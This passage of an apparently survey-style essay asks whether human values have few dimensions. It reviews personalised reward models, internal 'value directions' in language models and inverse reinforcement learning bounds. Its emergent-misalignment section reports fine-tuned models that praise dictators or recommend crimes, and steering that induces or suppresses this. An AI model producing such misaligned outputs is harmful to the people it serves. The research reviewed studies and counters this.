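Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, allows negative weights but penalises large ones. Fitting weights and basis functions together is unstable, because the two sets of unknowns multiply each other and the search can get stuck in a poor solution. They therefore start from a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, which has a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. The decomposition gives the closest low-rank approximation to the table. Once the basis functions are fixed, fitting a new person's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't have this instability. PReF also picks which questions to ask the new person.

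A newer version takes account of how little is known about each person. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent a person as a bell-shaped distribution with mean μᵤ and spread σᵤ, and do the same for each basis function. A person's weight on basis k depends on the distance between the two distributions in D dimensions:

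d² = (|μᵤ − μₖ|² + |σᵤ − σₖ|²) / D, with wᵤₖ proportional to exp(−d²/τ).

The constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest basis. A network estimates μᵤ and σᵤ for a new person from a few comparisons, without further fitting. During training, the method makes more cautious predictions when the bases disagree. Suppose someone has weight 0.5 on each of two bases, and one puts the chosen answer ahead by 3 while the other puts it behind by 1. The average lead is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing that answer, but Lee and colleagues lower it to 65%.

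The gains that *LoRe* reports for new people, compared with one reward model for everybody, are as follows.

| Data | New people | One model for all | *LoRe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PRISM is the most relevant of these to values. It records feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, and many of the prompts touch on values. The PersonalLLM result is less informative because each simulated person is a weighted mixture of the same ten reward models, so the table of rewards has rank at most ten. Success there shows that the method can find a low-rank structure where one exists.

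Shenfeld and colleagues say that ten answers from a new person are enough to fit the model to them, and that human evaluators preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. Lee and colleagues claim that their method beats both earlier ones on the three datasets in the table.

None of these figures measures how many dimensions people's preferences have. *LoRe* chose the number of basis functions, between 2 and 50, that predicted best on validation data. Beating default answers doesn't show that people differ either, since an answer tuned to what nearly everyone likes could do the same. A stricter test is to predict each person's choices using somebody else's weights and see whether the predictions get worse.

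### Does the personal part predict anything?

Eldagla and colleagues ran this test. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, uses the split from the first section into a population term w̄ and a personal deviation δᵤ:

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵤ).

The K columns of V are the basis vectors, and Vw̄ is the direction in embedding space that the whole population shares. Setting every δᵤ to zero gives everyone the same reward function, so the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much personalisation improves it.

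They applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from 15,000 people in five countries. Most of their work on Community Alignment used 200 people who had each made at least 50 usable choices in English (the median was 225). From PRISM they used 1,029 people, with only about a tenth as much data on each person.

On Community Alignment, an off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64.0% of new choices correctly. The new method added 3.0 percentage points, whether it had one basis vector or twenty. The change of −0.0007 from removing all the personal deviations is well within its standard deviation of 0.0019. One shared direction accounted for the whole gain. On both datasets, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen person's.

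Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether the deviations were small only because the model penalized large ones. Removing the penalty made no difference, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For people whose data weren't used to train the model, the shared direction predicted 66.6% of choices correctly. Fitting personal weights to five of each person's choices lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and fitting them to fifty gave 66.1%.

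A rerun of *LoRe* on the same data reached 99.5% accuracy on the choices it was trained on but only about 61% on new ones, below the off-the-shelf model. It had largely memorised the training data. The formatting error described in the first section had hidden this because it also affected the test data. Correcting it lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. In a second error, the released code used a column from an unrelated internal layer in place of the pretrained reward direction.

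According to a footnote in the new paper, the *LoRe* team confirmed in private correspondence that the formatting error had affected their published figures. The size of the effect is unclear. The published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%, so the published runs must have differed somehow from the released code. The new paper doesn't test PReF or the variational method, whose results might hold up.

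This null result is informative only if the method could have detected personal differences if they existed. Eldagla and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they simulated 60 people who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and had them judge answers from the same pool. Second, they took the real PRISM embeddings, split the participants into two groups, and planted a signal so that the groups appeared to want opposite things.

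| Data | Shared direction | Person's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 simulated people | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| PRISM, opposite preferences planted | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The method can detect large personal differences, but it could miss real preferences that are modest. The planted differences were very large. In PRISM, the weakest planted signal was half as long as the typical embedding difference between two answers. If that typical difference were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would carry only 1/64 of its length. The simulated people also never made mistakes or faced a close call, yet the method matched only about half of them to their own direction.

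The simulation also shows that predictive accuracy is a poor way to count dimensions. The simulated people's tastes involved ten concepts, some overlapping, but a single basis vector with positive and negative weights predicted 89% of their choices, and accuracy stopped improving at four vectors.

### Why a single basis vector has no meaning

Researchers often want to name the basis vectors, calling one "conciseness" and another "formality". In these models the names would be arbitrary, because different axes can produce the same rewards, as the first section showed. In general, replacing V with VM and every w with M⁻¹w, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every reward unchanged:

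(VM)(M⁻¹w) = Vw.

For Iris, Omar and Lena, keep clarity as a basis function but replace warmth with "clarity plus warmth".

| | Weights on clarity and warmth | Weights on clarity and "clarity plus warmth" |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Omar | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Lena | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

Every reward is the same as before, but in the new basis Omar seems to dislike clarity and Lena seems to have no separate interest in it. The reward functions themselves have a fixed meaning. In both descriptions, Omar's reward for an answer is its warmth score, and enough varied judgements would establish this reward up to an added constant.

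Restricting the weights reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. *LoRe* doesn't allow Omar's weight of −1, but it would allow a basis of "1.5 × clarity − 0.5 × warmth" and "1.5 × warmth − 0.5 × clarity", in which Iris has the permitted weights 0.75 and 0.25. PReF penalizes large weights, but its axes can still rotate. Principal components have fixed axes, apart from their signs, but only because the analysis orders them by variance.

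Limited data doesn't precisely determine the vector for even the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people from Community Alignment into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs of answers correlated at 0.92, and each predicted the other half's choices about as well as that half's own direction did. Presumably the two directions differ mostly in dimensions along which real answers rarely vary. It is therefore safer to compare two representations by their predictions than by their numerical values.

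Even when judged by its predictions, the shared direction is partly specific to its dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, less than the off-the-shelf model's 63.6%, while the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5% on the same split. It would therefore be wrong to treat either as a general direction of human values. It is also hard to say what the two directions reward. Of eleven named concepts, confidence was closest to the Community Alignment direction, with a cosine of 0.08. That is above chance but accounts for under 1% of the direction's squared length.

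### Two readings of the null result

The simplest interpretation is that people's preferences differ little in these data. Many questions people ask a chatbot have an answer that nearly everyone would prefer, and GPT-4o explained the votes on Chatbot Arena with reasons few people would reject, such as clarity and accuracy. If so, the choices that the shared direction gets wrong come mostly from haste, near-ties and features of the answers that the model fails to capture for anyone.

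The other possible explanation is that people do differ but the method doesn't detect how. Too little data on each person is a reasonable explanation for PRISM, but a less convincing one for Community Alignment, where personal weights gave no improvement even for people with hundreds of recorded choices.

The embeddings are the more likely cause. They came from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody, and that kind of training does little to preserve the features people disagree about. If the network has discarded such a feature, no choice of weights can recover it. Lee and colleagues retrain their whole network instead of using fixed embeddings, so their reported gains on PRISM are some evidence for this explanation. The evidence would be stronger if a person's own weights also predicted their choices better than a stranger's weights did. Preferences can also depend on the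 occasion, so a single direction may not fit all the choices of someone who wants jokes in a story but not in computer code.

Whose choices are included also matters. Eldagla and colleagues kept only the English-language choices from Community Alignment, which probably removed some of the differences between countries that the dataset was built to record.

On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the first reading. When people choose between typical chatbot answers, their shared preferences predict their choices much better than any individual differences researchers have so far extracted from fixed embeddings. This doesn't show that people's values vary along only one or a few dimensions, because few of these choices require giving up one value for another, and Schwartz's theory is about those trade-offs.

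Asking the same people to judge the same pairs of answers twice would help separate the two readings. If people contradict their own earlier choices about as often as they contradict each other, there is little personal preference to find. If they repeat their own choices but disagree with others, the differences are real, and the embeddings or the model don't capture them.

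## Do language models hold human values in a few internal directions?

Researchers have found single directions inside language models that strongly affect whether the models behave well or badly. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that a model holds human values as a whole in a few directions. Different directions affect different kinds of bad behaviour, and a direction found in one fine-tuned model can have the opposite of the intended effect in another. A direction also describes very little without the rest of the network.

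### How researchers find and test a direction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model used in several of the studies below, has 48 layers and 5,120 activations per word at each layer.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Suppose a network had only two activations, and honest answers produced (2, 5) and (4, 5) while dishonest ones produced (2, 1) and (4, 1). The averages are (3, 5) and (3, 1). Their difference is (0, 4), so the second activation tracks honesty in these examples. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple model such as a logistic regression that predicts a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

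To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see what the model writes. If h is a list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, then

steering replaces h with h + αv, and ablation replaces h with h − (h · v)v.

With v = (0, 1) and h = (3, 4), steering with α = 2 gives (3, 6) and ablation gives (3, 0). In a third method, patching, researchers copy activations from one model into another while both process the same text, then measure how the second model's output changes. Each method needs a control, such as a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

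### A direction for wellbeing

In an early study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), Freire, Tan and Emmons used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums. They put both scenarios into one sentence, embedded it with the scenarios in each order, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences and kept only the first component.

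That one component identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time. BERT-large, an older language model that researchers had trained on the dataset's labelled examples, reached 74.6%. Freire and colleagues used the labels only to decide which end of the component meant "pleasant". Accuracy levelled off when they used between 10 and 50 components.

The 73.7% figure is the best result from several models and seven sentence templates, and the choice of template mattered a lot. The dataset also made the direction easier to find. The two toothbrush scenarios differ in little except pleasantness, so pleasantness is probably a large part of the variation the analysis picks up. The study shows that ordinary training gives a model usable information about pleasantness, but it can't show that wellbeing is one-dimensional. The rankings also reflect what a typical person in the United States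 would find pleasant, which is narrower than human values.

### One layer and four components

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used patching to look for the effects of alignment training. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. For 80 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences, Chaudhury measured

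Δ = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

Copying the tuned model's activations into the original model raised Δ, mostly when the copied activations came from the middle layers. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the gain from how far apart the two models' activations were at each layer. Only layer 8 of the 16 kept a nonzero coefficient. Copying just the four largest components of the tuned activations had nearly the same effect as copying all of them (161.6 against 160.3).

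This is weak evidence that alignment is low-dimensional. It comes from one pair of models and a small sample, and the paper is inconsistent on several points. The four components hold about 15% of the variance according to the text, but 0.986 according to a table. The result is much more interesting if the correct figure is 15%, because components that hold 98.6% of the variance would be expected to work as well as the full set. The important layer is layer 8 according to the text, but the table of components is for layer 9. Chaudhury also writes that the tuned model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example answers, but labels it in a figure as trained with DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

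The coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so larger differences between the models at that layer were associated with smaller gains. This fits poorly with the idea that the layer is responsible for the alignment. Patching a middle layer also doesn't isolate that layer's effect, because its activations already include what the tuned model's earlier layers have added. The four components summarise the tuned model's overall activations rather than the changes made by tuning, so they may have little to do with values.

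### Emergent misalignment

Stronger evidence for influential directions comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad outputs makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

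Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To find its cause inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, steered the model with each, and identified the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

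The most powerful of these, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model's behaviour changes broadly.

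*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four openly available models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and single features could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior.

Nadaf looked for such a structure before any bad training by running Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf kept four directions for each of four subject areas. The four sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

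Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning prevented all misalignment, but removing them afterward eliminated only 36% of it. Removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice itself. This may therefore have taken away the model's ability to portray any bad character, not just its tendency to misbehave.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between words. They fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the heads by how far each pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five heads with their versions from before fine-tuning reduced misalignment, though the test used only nine questions.

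### Where a single direction fails

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against a general misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues confirmed this for advice-style data in Olmo-3.1-32B, where the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. But the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04, which means they were essentially unrelated.

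They then ablated the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice, and misalignment more than tripled. Ablating that model's own direction reduced misalignment. The table compares these results with the other experiments. The studies used different questions and judges, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Random control |
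|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: persona directions removed during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: five heads replaced, medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: five heads replaced, financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: five heads replaced, sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Li and colleagues: own direction ablated | 4.48% | 1.30% | – |
| Li and colleagues: insecure-code direction ablated | 4.48% | 15.28% | – |

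Format explains part of the difference between code and advice. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer functions with the same content, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original. Across the models and datasets they tested, switching from an advice format to code cut misalignment by about half.

They also found that the further a question was from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. The relationship is probably weaker than this suggests, since they reported the best layer for each combination and appear to have correlated averages over groups of up to 20 questions. Still, models that they only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern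 of this kind, so training on bad data doesn't seem to just switch on a general evil character.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Nadaf, who found that code shared its persona directions with the other subjects. Nadaf derived those directions by describing a speaker to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, while Li and colleagues measured what fine-tuning had changed. A model could represent recklessness the same way across subjects and still learn bad behaviour from code without relying on that representation.

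Surface features of the training data can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on risky financial advice returned to normal after just 40 safe examples, then seemed to resist a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, but in this study those turns didn't consistently match the model's behaviour.

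How researchers score behaviour affects how many directions they find. Most of these studies have a judge model give each answer a single alignment score, and one direction can look sufficient if it changes that score. When Wang and colleagues scored several kinds of misbehaviour separately, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

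### Representations with more dimensions

Other researchers have built value representations from what models write. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to extract value words from a large collection of model outputs and remove near-duplicates, then scored 33 models on these values. Each model answered under 21 prompts designed to bring out particular values, which gave 693 "subjects". A principal component analysis yielded five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

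Ye and colleagues report that these factors fit the models' values better than Schwartz's do, and better predict the safety of the models' answers. But the number of factors depends partly on the prompts. The 693 subjects are 33 models playing 21 roles each, so some of the variation comes from the roles the researchers chose. The factors also describe differences between outputs and needn't correspond to directions inside any one model.

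UniVaR, the method in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025), keeps many more dimensions. It learns a representation from the value-related outputs of eight language models, without human labels. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used it to compare the values that 15 models express in 25 languages. A high-dimensional representation can preserve cultural differences that five factors would merge. But the researchers chose to use many dimensions, so their use doesn't show that fewer would be inadequate.

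### Does training on one value change the others?

If a model's values were all tied to one direction for goodness, training on any good value should improve the rest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how values affect each other. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, using both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They compared results for 49 training values, because the other 17 had too little preference data.

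Next they tested each copy on situations in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the original model's average alignment with some value, from 0 to 1, and a′ its alignment after training on another value. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if alignment rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

For example, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so G = 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives G = −0.25.

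Liu and colleagues then tried to predict G from the models before this training. They had each base model write answers for and against each value, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer to get a "persona vector" for the value. If two values' vectors pointed in similar directions, training on one value should help the other.

The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects of training, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. The highest possible score was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might help fairness more than training on fairness helps honesty. The activations therefore contain information about how values affect each other, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variance in the rankings.

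The written descriptions may have been a weaker comparison than necessary. Pellert and colleagues found that raw text embeddings of values all looked alike until they subtracted the average embedding, and the same step might have helped here. Text showing each value in use predicted the effects better than the descriptions did, though not as well as activations.

The vectors also helped predict how reliably a model would keep to its values. Liu and colleagues trained versions of one model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted text that violated those values into the models' conversations. Models trained on values with more similar vectors kept to them more reliably (a rank correlation of 0.43).

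These results don't establish the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues sort a larger list of 266 values into four groups, called attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity, which predict the effects of training better than two existing classifications. But values in the same group have different vectors, so the group labels can't replace the vectors. The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the models they trained, which matters for transferring values between models.

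### The elephant objection

The online post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems can learn human values only if those values have few dimensions. Its evidence includes *Alignment Is Localized* and the work on decomposed reward models. One commenter adds emergent misalignment as evidence, suggesting that if one or a few directions control whether a model is good or evil, a very small part of the model must contain its understanding of morality.

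Another commenter objects that this confuses dimension with description length. A direction for goodness works only because the rest of the network already encodes what goodness is, so the numbers that make up the direction don't describe goodness by themselves. A model probably has one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number. The number of directions also doesn't predict how much data a mind would need to learn what goodness or an elephant is.

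The first reader accepts much of this but replies that the model's idea of goodness is in the weights that the direction activates, which connect it to everything else the model knows. But a model with 8 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 GB, and it also holds a great deal of other knowledge. A decent approximation of goodness must therefore fit in 8 GB or less.

The reply is right that the description length is finite, but 8 GB is 64 billion bits, which is a very loose limit. The same limit applies to every concept in the model, including that of an elephant, so it doesn't show that goodness is simple. It is also compatible with the thesis of *complexity of value*, which is only that a short program would not be enough. To find a tighter limit, we would need to know which weights the concept of goodness needs, and this would be difficult to work out because goodness depends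 on other concepts, such as pain, promises and people, which the model also uses for other purposes.

The limit also applies only to the model's approximation of goodness. If that approximation is wrong in unfamiliar cases, a correct description could be longer. The first reader guesses that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in how people judge actions, but this is a claim about dimension, which the size of the network doesn't support.

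Both sides can be right because the length depends on whether the recipient already has the network. A direction of 4,096 numbers at one byte each takes about 4 KB, but a recipient without the network would need up to 8 GB more to store it. Even with the network, the direction can't be more accurate than the concept it points to, and the wellbeing direction was wrong about a quarter of the time.

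## How many judgements would it take to learn someone's values?

Nobody has a reliable number. One calculation gives over a million demonstrations if values have ten dimensions and up to 21 billion if they have a thousand. These figures are presented as minimums, but they are only numbers that would be enough, and fewer might do. The number depends heavily on what the learner already knows about people. Some questions about a person's values would stay open no matter how much of their behaviour a machine observed.

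### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn as much reward as possible from a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The data are usually demonstrations, such as recordings of someone driving, but judgements of chatbot answers can also be used. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat a chatbot as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word or piece of a word. That setting has no reward function, so engineers have to learn one from human data.

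Most of this work assumes that people care less about later rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor below 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards could explain a given behaviour. In the version that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents, someone who always takes action 1 is behaving optimally exactly when, for every other action a,

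(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving from state to state under action 1 and action a. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onwards if the person keeps taking action 1. The condition therefore requires that action 1 lead, on average, to states at least as good as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, so Ng and Russell also favoured rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin.

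### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the true reward. They assume that the reward of a state s is a weighted sum w · φ(s) of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

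μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected total reward of the policy is then w · μ(π). Suppose an expert's feature expectations are (6, 2) and an apprentice's are (5.95, 2.05). Their expected total rewards differ by at most 0.05 whatever the weights are, so the apprentice does about as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wanted.

The algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It repeats this until the margin is at most ε. A suitable random mixture of the policies on the list then comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations.

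The expert's feature expectations have to come from a limited number m of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that, to come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
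| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* uses this formula to argue that machines could learn human values only if those values have few dimensions. Its author thinks they do, because evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels, which allowed small genetic changes to adjust behaviour. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is encouraging, since lossy compression would be expected to produce it. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

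*The big picture of alignment talk part 1* contains a precursor to this idea. One reader summarised its argument as saying that the genome is small, so the sources of human values that people can't learn from their surroundings are no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a rough face detector. The reader asked whether this contradicts the complexity of value thesis.

The calculation doesn't support the conclusion. Abbeel and Ng proved that their number of demonstrations is sufficient, but the post presents it as necessary. A guarantee of success with 21 billion demonstrations doesn't rule out success with a thousand. Showing that high-dimensional values are unlearnable would require a proof that every method fails with fewer than 21 billion.

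Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the formula requires. In one, an expert moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 features and γ = 0.99. The formula would require about a billion demonstrations at the post's settings, but Abbeel and Ng came close to the expert's performance with a few. They measured success differently, as a share of the expert's reward, but the formula would still require about 100,000 demonstrations with a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible total reward. In a driving simulator, one two-minute drive per style was enough to imitate five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

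Later theory removed most of the difference between ten dimensions and a thousand. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a similar guarantee in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most ε/3.

Covering the same reward functions as Abbeel and Ng takes about twice as many features. Even so, with γ = 0.9 and no other approximation errors, the formula gives 1.2 million demonstrations for ten original features and 2.0 million for a thousand, an increase by a factor of less than 2, down from 177. Syed and Schapire believe this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The older proof requires the estimate of each feature to become more accurate as features are added. This is unnecessary because the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in total reward can't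 exceed the largest error in any single feature.

The post also calls ε = 0.1 a 10% tolerance, but ε is an absolute amount of reward. With γ = 0.9, the total reward can reach 10, so 0.1 is 1% of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.1%. Setting ε to 10% of the maximum reduces the number of demonstrations required by Abbeel and Ng's formula to about 12,000 for k = 10 and 2.1 million for k = 1,000, whatever the discount factor.

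These figures are for performing as well as the expert, which doesn't require learning the expert's weights. They also assume that someone has already listed the right features. Learning the weights gets harder as dimensions are added, and counting bits gives a rough minimum. Suppose each weight is equally likely to take any of four values, independently of the rest. Each weight then carries two bits, and a choice between two options gives at most one bit, so ten weights need at least 20 choices and a thousand need at least 2,000. Noisy answers and poorly chosen questions would raise both numbers, but the argument gives no reason to expect billions of choices.

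### The elbow test

The post proposes a test that doesn't depend on the theorem. Researchers would ask people to make pairwise comparisons about values and record how well the first N answers predict the later ones. If values have k dimensions, the predictions should improve more slowly once N reaches somewhere between the order of k log k and k². For ten dimensions, the post predicts this slowdown at around 150 comparisons. Since 10 ln 10 is about 23 and 10² is 100, the figure of 150 includes a constant that the post doesn't explain.

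Nobody appears to have tested how many judgements it would take to learn someone's values. Eldagla and colleagues came fairly close when they fitted personal weights to between five and fifty of each person's choices, but the weights didn't improve predictions, so the results can't show where accuracy would level off as choices are added.

Even if the curve had an elbow, it would be hard to interpret. The error in estimating k weights from N judgements usually shrinks smoothly, roughly in proportion to k/N. Accuracy also stops improving when it reaches the limit set by people's inconsistency, or when the model can't represent further differences. The point where the curve levels off can therefore understate the number of dimensions, as it did in Eldagla and colleagues' simulation. A more informative test would give the same questions to simulated people whose values have either ten or a hundred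 dimensions, add realistic errors to their answers, and check which simulated curve the real one resembles.

### What experience adds

Even if evolution passed motivation through a few channels, the values people end up with could be complicated. A commenter on the post argues that the brain's innate rewards may be fairly simple, but that what a mind learns also depends on its experience, which contains a great deal of information. Similarly, a neural network trained with a simple objective on complicated data can behave in complicated ways. If two children have the same innate desire for approval, one raised in a monastery might come to value silence, while the other, raised in a family of traders, might come to value hard bargaining.

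The commenter also doubts that the narrow genetic channel is needed to explain whatever simplicity values have, because any effective learning algorithm already favours simple solutions. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) describes a mechanism consistent with this objection, in which values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn from experience and that are tied to behaviour partly through low-level reward signals. The essay is speculative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

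The replies narrow the disagreement but don't remove it. The post's author claims only that evolved agents with limited resources send their goals through a narrow interface, which is compatible with complicated learned values on the other side. The objector accepts that values don't fill all of a brain's spare capacity.

The objection is correct that simple innate rewards don't put a useful limit on the description length of learned values. But learning those values needn't take many judgements, because a machine needs judgements only for information it doesn't already have. A language model has been trained on a large part of what people have written about monasteries and bargaining, so it may need only a few answers from a person to infer which of the two they prefer.

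### Starting from a human-like representation

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a learner does better when its similarity judgements match people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Groups of 20 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on each of ten aspects: morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, compassion, enjoyability, difficulty, and effects on popularity and social status. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were.

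The learning task was a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose from ten actions and received the chosen action's average human rating plus a little noise. It predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, using similarities from one of 20 language models. In this learning phase, it could use only 25 of the 50 actions. Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 without letting it learn further.

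They measured how human-like each model was by the rank correlation between its similarities and people's, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. They then correlated this measure with how well the agents performed.

| | Reward while learning | Bad choices while learning | Reward on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
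| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
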